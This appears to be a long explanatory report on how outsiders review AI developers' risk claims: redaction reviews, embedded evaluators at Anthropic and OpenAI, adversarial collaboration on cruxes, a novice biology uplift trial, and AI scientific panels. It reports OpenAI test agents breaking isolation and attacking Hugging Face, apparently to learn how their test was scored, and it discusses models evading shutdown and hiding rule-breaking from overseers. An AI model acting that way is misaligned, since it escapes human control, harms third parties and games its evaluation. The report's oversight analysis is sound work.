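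The materiality criterion had more effect in the pilot. Anthropic had redacted information about how much more effective computing power it used to train Opus 4 than earlier models, and about the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR considered these details important to its own conclusions and recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power with METR, and it gave some details of how the two models differed, but the figures stayed secret.

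These criteria don't cover evidence that a developer never puts in its report. The R&D section had no redactions for METR to review, yet it relied heavily on private tests, internal monitoring and the survey. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published more of that material. In March it also did not assess what Anthropic had left out of the report and shared only in private correspondence. A developer could pass a review of its redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the report. Reviewers could close this gap by listing the kinds of private evidence that affected their conclusions and applying the same four criteria to each.

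### Outside reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, and they and OpenAI published reports in August. According to METR's report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

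Investigators of an incident have an advantage over reviewers of a risk estimate because they can examine what happened, but by then the harm has already occurred. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the AI's behaviour.

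Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitoring that covers only some of its models. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but its argument is sound, because a reviewer who arrives just before release can't observe what a model did inside the company months earlier.

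### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

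The companies and evaluators then had to negotiate terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a dispute over what reviewers could publish. Both developers had sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR publicly proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

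On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

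This fixes the main weakness of the earlier reviews, but so far only for METR. NDTV reports that Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

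SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is at the first level. Anthropic has reason to be cautious here, since a detailed review could help an attacker. But the company could redact dangerous details without having the power to block an unfavourable conclusion.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit research laboratory will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviours such as deception. METR will look for bad behaviour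 in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assess its monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the programme itself, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Under the terms he quotes, METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some, and Mowshowitz reasonably compares its role to contract work.

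Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo sees and the evidence it publishes in support of them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

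Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI when an employee gets something wrong, but it makes staff interviews less useful for catching the company's mistakes. METR's pilot review found that a developer's first official answer can be wrong.

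In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

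Outside evaluators with good formal access still learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't determine who is right, but an access agreement could state in advance what employees may tell an evaluator.

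### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. This creates less dependence than a salary would, but a company could still withdraw the access.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a closer relationship with Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture has a reason to keep a valuable partner happy, even if it is too large to depend on Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter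 that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. Pooling the money would make it harder for one company to punish a critical reviewer. But all the money would still come from the industry, so the fund would need managers whom the developers can't replace.

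The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, planned to release a standard for independent evaluations at its public launch, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. But a voluntary standard protects reviewers only if enough of them refuse work that doesn't meet it, because otherwise a developer can hire someone less demanding.

The choice of reviewer therefore matters as much as payment. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps select the company's board, could make that choice instead. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the trust may request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

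The pool of reviewers is also small. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated incidents at both companies, and agreed to work inside both. It also led a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets a good example by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's staff can compare companies in a way few others can. But if METR overlooks a danger at one company, it may well overlook it at the others, so developers should sometimes use reviewers who work differently.

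### What the law adds

A company can end a voluntary arrangement for outside review or let it lapse. A legal duty removes that option, but its value depends on what the law requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. Readers can then see whether anyone outside the company checked the estimate, but a developer can satisfy the disclosure rule by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

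Courts can go further than embedded evaluators because they can compel a company to hand over documents. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit is slow and comes after the event, so an audit law would need to give reviewers some of the courts' power to obtain documents before a release. It would also need to specify who appoints the reviewers, what they may see and what they may publish.

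## Finding the cause of a disagreement and testing it

Outside reviewers can find errors in a risk estimate, but correcting the errors doesn't always bring people closer together. Two specialists can read the same evidence, find nothing wrong with it and still give estimates that differ by a factor of 100. Adversarial collaboration is a procedure for finding out why. It usually has four steps:

1. Each side states its estimate and its reasons, and shows that it can summarise the other side's case fairly.
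2. The two sides look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate.
3. Each side forecasts the answer to each crux and says what its estimate would become if the answer were yes and if it were no.
4. Researchers study the most informative crux, using a method that both sides accepted beforehand.

The third step lets the organisers work out which crux is worth studying before anyone pays for the study.

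### How far a crux can narrow a gap

Suppose two groups estimate the chance that AI will help someone cause a major epidemic by 2040. The worried group says 20% and the sceptics say 1%. They consider a possible crux: will a trial in the next two years find that a model at least doubles novices' success at a harmless laboratory procedure? These are their invented forecasts:

| | Worried group | Sceptics | Gap (points) |
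|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trial finds a doubling | 30% | 5% | |
| Estimate of epidemic risk if it does | 34% | 10.5% | 23.5 |
| Estimate of epidemic risk if it doesn't | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 |
| Estimate of epidemic risk now | 20% | 1% | 19 |

Each group's present estimate has to equal the average of its two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. For the worried group, 0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 14 = 20. If a group's numbers don't match, it has made a mistake, and the organisers can ask it to reconsider them.

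To calculate the expected gap after the trial, the organisers need a single probability that it will find a doubling. The geometric mean of the two groups' odds gives about 13%. The expected gap is then 0.13 × 23.5 + 0.87 × 13.5, or 14.8 points. Resolving the crux should therefore close about a fifth of the gap on average, even though a finding of doubling would push the groups further apart.

The gap narrows only because the groups expect different results from the trial. If they agreed on how likely a doubling was, the expected gap afterwards would be the same as the gap now, however much the result would change each group's view. A good crux therefore has to be a question whose answer would change the groups' views and on which their forecasts differ.

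### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, followed the first three steps in April and May 2023. It had already run a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the chance of human extinction from AI but often agreed about short-term developments. The reasoning above implies that strong short-term cruxes would be hard to find.

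*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in which the Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried participants were mostly AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended several of them. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The participants also debated on an online forum.

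The dispute was about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
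| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five points, but little of that was due to debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell.

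Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group had. However, the sceptics received extra reading on AI risk and question sessions with people who work on it, so the study was a more thorough test of whether the sceptics would be persuaded than of whether the other group would.

### The best cruxes and what they were worth

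Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each. They then measured how much each answer would be worth to a participant. Let *p* be her present estimate, *c* her chance that the answer is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ her estimates after a yes and after a no. The value of information is

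VOI = *c* × D(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀),

where D(*q*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), which grows as the new estimate *q* moves away from *p*. In the report's example, a participant puts the risk at 20% and the chance of a yes at 35%. A yes would raise her estimate to 28% and a no would lower it to 15.7%. The answer would give her about 2% of the information she would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. By this measure, the best question for each participant was worth a median of 5.3% in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

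The crux expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair they call Blake and Yael, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and 22.9%. If the answer to the crux question were yes, the gap between them would widen from 22.7 to about 30 points, because Yael's estimate would rise and Blake's would hardly change. If the answer were no, the gap would narrow to 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the crux would reduce the expected gap by about 5%, to 21.48 points, but they seem to have taken that percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement and applied it to the gap in points.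 Calculating the expected gap directly from the published forecasts gives 21.7 points. By either figure, the best crux found in two months of work would be expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

Other questions helped less or made things worse. Questions about faster economic growth in the United States and a legal requirement to test models before release had no value for the median member of either group. If several respected alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people on its own side would change their minds.

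The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years was 30%, against 40% for the worried group. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A test that ends in 2030 can do little to resolve a disagreement about the next four centuries or about how far to trust theory.

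With 11 people in each group, the ranking of most cruxes is uncertain, and someone may still think of a better crux. Still, the result makes it seem less likely that a single safety evaluation will reconcile the two camps.

### Which cruxes have been answered

Most of the cruxes are about whether something will happen by 2030, so they can be resolved before then only if it happens.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to the METR crux because it showed agents breaking into another company's systems, but it does not settle the crux. METR's findings about what those agents did, and why, do not establish that models can copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown outside a test. The crux's wording may also cause a new dispute, because avoiding shutdown could mean either starting a second copy when someone switches off the first or breaking into a well-guarded data centre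 and running there. One sceptic in the study had already objected that models might meet the criteria "only barely".

The question about required testing is also still open. The White House accord of September 2026 would not count as a "yes" because it is voluntary.

One forecast from the earlier tournament can already be checked. The superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, and the superforecasters' larger error is some reason to trust them less about the speed of progress. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, so a sceptic could accept the error without changing their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

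### Do language models help novices towards biological weapons?

Experiments can help more when a dispute is narrower. Early studies reached different conclusions about whether language models help novices make progress towards biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour, and the organisers concluded that chatbots could make dangerous knowledge easier to obtain. No group did the exercise without a chatbot, so it could not measure uplift. In early 2024, the RAND Corporation found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. OpenAI found that answers written with its model were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

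These studies tested planning and finding information, but not whether participants could make anything work in a laboratory. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes existing uplift studies for having too few participants, lacking control conditions and using methods too different to compare.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biosecurity experts and superforecasters about the same dispute. The institute asked when a model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting exam described earlier. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030 and said it would raise their estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic. OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

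This was a crux in the full sense, and the answer came at least five years before most of the experts expected it. But the question was about an exam, so someone who believes that novices fail because they lack hands-on skill could accept the score and still deny that the model was dangerous.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that belief directly in a trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The only instruction they received was safety training and,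 before the random assignment, four hours of general training in using language models.

The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers registered in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three tasks at the core of the sequence.

| | Models and internet | Internet only |
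|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Rate that experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

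Most of the other outcomes were better in the group with models. That group did better on four of the five tasks, although no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. It also finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and compared how many people completed each one. The share was larger in the group with models for 21 of the steps.

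The researchers then combined the five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that language models raise a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the models help at all. For completing the whole core sequence of three tasks, they estimated a factor of only 1.3, not the 2.7 that multiplying 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 would give.

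People with and without access to language models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with access became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers that novices would have had trouble catching.

### Two readings of the same trial

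A sceptic can point out that the trial tested the claim she disputes and found no effect on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, even though the models did well on exams. The experts had also badly overestimated the models. They predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core sequence, but if that were the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. Their prediction of 12% for people with only the internet was much more consistent with the results, since that rate would give five or fewer successes among 76 about 9% of the time. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where a real attacker might fail.

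A worried reader can answer that so few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting an effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The experts had predicted that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is still inside the trial's interval. Participants with models got further through almost every step, and might have finished with more time. They were also beginners at using models, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Nine people with almost no laboratory experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than sceptics believe.

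Both readings are reasonable given the data, because the trial is too small to show which is right. One simple hypothesis is that models make no difference to the success rate for completing the core sequence, and another is that they double it. The observed counts are about 2.6 times as likely under the first, if each hypothesis is given the base rate that fits it best. A worried reader who began 80% sure of the doubling should now be 61% sure, and a sceptic who began at 10% should now be at about 4%, which leaves them 57 points apart. A trial ten times as large with the same success rates would favour "no difference" by about 13,000 to 1, and both readers would end up less than 0.1% sure of the doubling.

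A larger trial could therefore settle this part of the dispute. Because the participants were novices working alone, it could not show what a trained biologist or a well-funded group could do with the same models. It also could not show whether anyone would attempt an attack or settle whether a factor of 1.4 is "meaningful", which is a judgment about values.

One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The registered outcome and the blind assessment also left the funders little room to influence the result.

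### Why the result is ageing

By the time Hong and colleagues published, Anthropic was writing a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than any in the trial. Even GPT-5 was available to participants only in the trial's last weeks. The researchers warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

A finding of no uplift becomes outdated sooner than a finding of uplift. If an old model helps novices, a more capable one without safeguards probably will too, and a newer model might help even where an old one didn't. People also get better at using models, and software can increasingly carry out the steps that novices find hardest. The comparison group is changing as well. To create a group without AI in 2025, the researchers had to block the AI summaries in search results, so "internet only" already described a situation that few people are in.

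Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the trials that exist to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores:

*U* = β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + β*ₙBₙ*

*U* is the success rate with a model divided by the rate without one, each *B* is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. Developers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. The approach is sensible in principle, but there are too few trials to estimate the weights. Three trials and three benchmarks would produce a perfect fit that would not help predict the next model's uplift. The novice trial is another reason for caution, because models with excellent exam results gave their users no clear advantage in the laboratory.

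For now, a trial's report should list the models it covers and include a cutoff score on a benchmark. Nobody should rely on a reassuring result for models that score above the cutoff.

### Agreeing on predictions before the next trial

Registering a trial in advance settles what the researchers will measure, but not what others will conclude. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend designing trials around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. By that standard the novice trial is reassuring, because both of its intervals have an upper limit of 2.62, but it can't reassure someone who would worry about a doubling. If in June 2025 each side had named the smallest increase that would concern it, readers would know whose concern the results had addressed.

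The forecasts collected for the trial did part of this work. They made it plain how far the result fell below expectations. But a single prediction that pools many people's views can't show which camp should change its mind. Before the next trial, named sceptics and worried specialists could each publish:

- the success rates they expect in both groups;
- the smallest uplift they would consider dangerous;
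- their estimate of the wider risk after each possible result;
- what they would conclude if hardly anyone finished.

The last item would have been valuable in 2025. If both sides had been asked about it in advance, they might have seen that a rare outcome could not show which of them was right, and might have agreed to count completed steps as well. Agreeing beforehand would have prevented sceptics from later dismissing that measure as irrelevant and worried specialists from turning to it only because the main outcome had disappointed them.

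Psychologists have shown that opponents can run experiments together. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), Bowes and colleagues tested three competing hypotheses about whether people on the political right, or at both extremes, are slower to revise their beliefs when they see evidence. They first needed a definition of rigidity that every side would accept. They then ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants in total.

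*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, especially at the start, but thought the research was better for it. Few abandoned their theory. More often, they came away with a clearer idea of when each side's theory holds. These findings are probably too positive, because nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied.

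The extra work at the start is a drawback when models change every few months. Language models might reduce that work. *AI Assists Adversarial Collaboration in Debate on Minority Salience* describes a dispute among psychologists in which language models organised the information, structured the debate and proposed experiments. Both sides of a dispute about the dangers of language models would need to check such proposals carefully.

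A more serious danger is that opponents will agree on a test that matters to neither of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test peripheral claims. Biosecurity specialists could make the same mistake. Both camps might accept another trial of lone novices on a harmless procedure because it is safe and familiar, even if their real disagreement is about what a trained team could do.

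## Scientific panels and the recording of dissent

Adversarial collaboration suits two camps who disagree about a question they can test. A government that wants to know what a whole field thinks usually turns to a scientific panel, whose members read the existing research and write a report on what it supports. Unlike the panels that score evaluations, these panels seldom produce new data. Disagreements can disappear from the report as members draft it.

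Three international panels assess the risks of AI. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act Scientific Panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
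|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes members | Governments and international bodies, for the advisory panel | The Secretary-General, after an open call | Experts apply through an open call |
| Who appoints them | The chair appoints the writers | The General Assembly | The European Commission |
| Interests | The principles call for transparency | Members must disclose them, but the July report included no declarations | Declarations must be public |
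| Who controls the text | The chair | The panel | The panel |
| Dissent | Advisory panel members may add a footnote or appendix | A general statement that members do not endorse every point | Depends on the panel's rules of procedure |
| What the output can trigger | Nothing directly | Discussion among governments | Action by the AI Office |

### A chair with the final word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the original rules for handling disagreement in the Safety Report. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chose the writers and had the final say on scope and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments commented on drafts. If its members could not reach consensus, the chair decided. Members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

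This rule is good because it lets the chair settle the text without hiding the objection. But only the advisory panel had the right to dissent, not the writers or outside reviewers, who may know more about a particular claim. The procedures also formally covered only the first report, which came out in two versions.

The interim version, published in May 2024, ended with a short section headed "Differing views". It recorded a concern that the report's language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its influence on policymakers. This objection to tone didn't identify a mistaken claim or offer another estimate, so readers would have learned little from it about where the science was disputed.

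The 2026 edition has no section for differing views. Its disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. This protects contributors from having to answer for every sentence, but it also keeps readers from knowing which conclusions a given expert accepts.

Disagreement appears in the text mostly as a range of possibilities. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They give reasons each might happen, such as a shortage of data or AI systems speeding up AI research. The 2025 edition similarly described expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control as varying greatly. This wording is honest, but it could describe an evenly split field or one with a few outliers. The 2026 edition drew on work by the OECD, an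 organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute to make the scenarios more specific.

Over 100 experts contributed to the Safety Report, and the reviewers from industry included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers considered the reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' responses. If the Safety Report did the same, outsiders could see which objections the writers had rejected, including any from companies whose products the report assesses.

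### How the UN chose its 40 members

The UN panel began with an open call in autumn 2025 that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. He proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality. In March the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

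Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The United Nations states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The panel's reports go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments and other groups that has no power to make binding rules.

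Some members of the UN panel work for AI companies. Joelle Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú*, a Slovak news report, also lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a researcher at Microsoft. The EU panel would exclude them because its members may not be employees or contractors of an AI provider during their term, according to the rule quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

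It is defensible either to include AI company employees on scientific panels or to exclude them. These employees know things about training and testing that outsiders don't, and United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels use private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. A panel that can discuss systemic risks in general terms may benefit from including them, but one that can trigger enforcement against a company has much stronger reasons to exclude that company's employees.

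Governments, like companies, can create conflicts of interest. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia. A panel member's promise to act independently is harder to rely on when her government could punish her for a finding.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments in the General Assembly could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that doesn't explain how its rules should be made. At the IPCC, an assembly of governments decides the rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. Leaving the rules to scientists gives governments less control, but someone still has to write and publish them.

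### The preliminary report and its critics

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that the panel has a mandate to document disagreement but smoothed it over into a consensus, noting only that "no member endorses every point".

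That note is uninformative because it could be true whether the panel's members agree about almost everything or 19 of them reject the main conclusion. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and each of the 40 members independently accepts each claim with a probability of 95%. The chance that a particular member accepts all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance that none of the 40 members accepts them all is about 79%.

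Tucker and colleagues also complain about undisclosed interests. The report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. The critics stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

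Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the UN privately assessed candidates' declarations for conflicts of interest before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. That partly answers the complaint about managing interests, but not the one about publishing them. Other bodies vary in how much they disclose. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of members' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a committee review them.

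The dispute grew in September. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. Sharing a donor with an AI company is a less direct tie than being paid by it, and a conflict of interest doesn't show that anyone altered a finding. But readers can't judge how serious a conflict is unless they know who had it, how much money was involved and whether that member took part in the relevant discussion. The panel would have been in a much better position had it published these details itself in July.

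Tucker and colleagues also make the good point that the preliminary report relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about AI capabilities, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel can hardly avoid this, because developers hold much of the data, but it could label each important result with who produced it and whether anyone independent had checked it.

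Their criticism of the panel's priorities is harder to assess. They think the report gives too much space to catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems and too little to the harms of existing ones, and they observe that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. The emphasis may still be right if those risks are large enough. The critics want the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics, which would help whether or not the emphasis is right. The article discloses that Dignum herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

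### What the UN brief claims about the Hugging Face attack

On 21 September, the UN panel released a brief on the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Independent investigators had already examined the attack. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

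This separation lets readers disagree with part of the brief without rejecting all of it. Its claims fall into three groups. Some are about events, such as whether agents left their test environment, and investigators can check these against records. Others are about causes. The panel's default explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and its more serious concern is that agents can acquire their own goals from current training methods, deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they do. The rest are forecasts about systems that don't exist yet.

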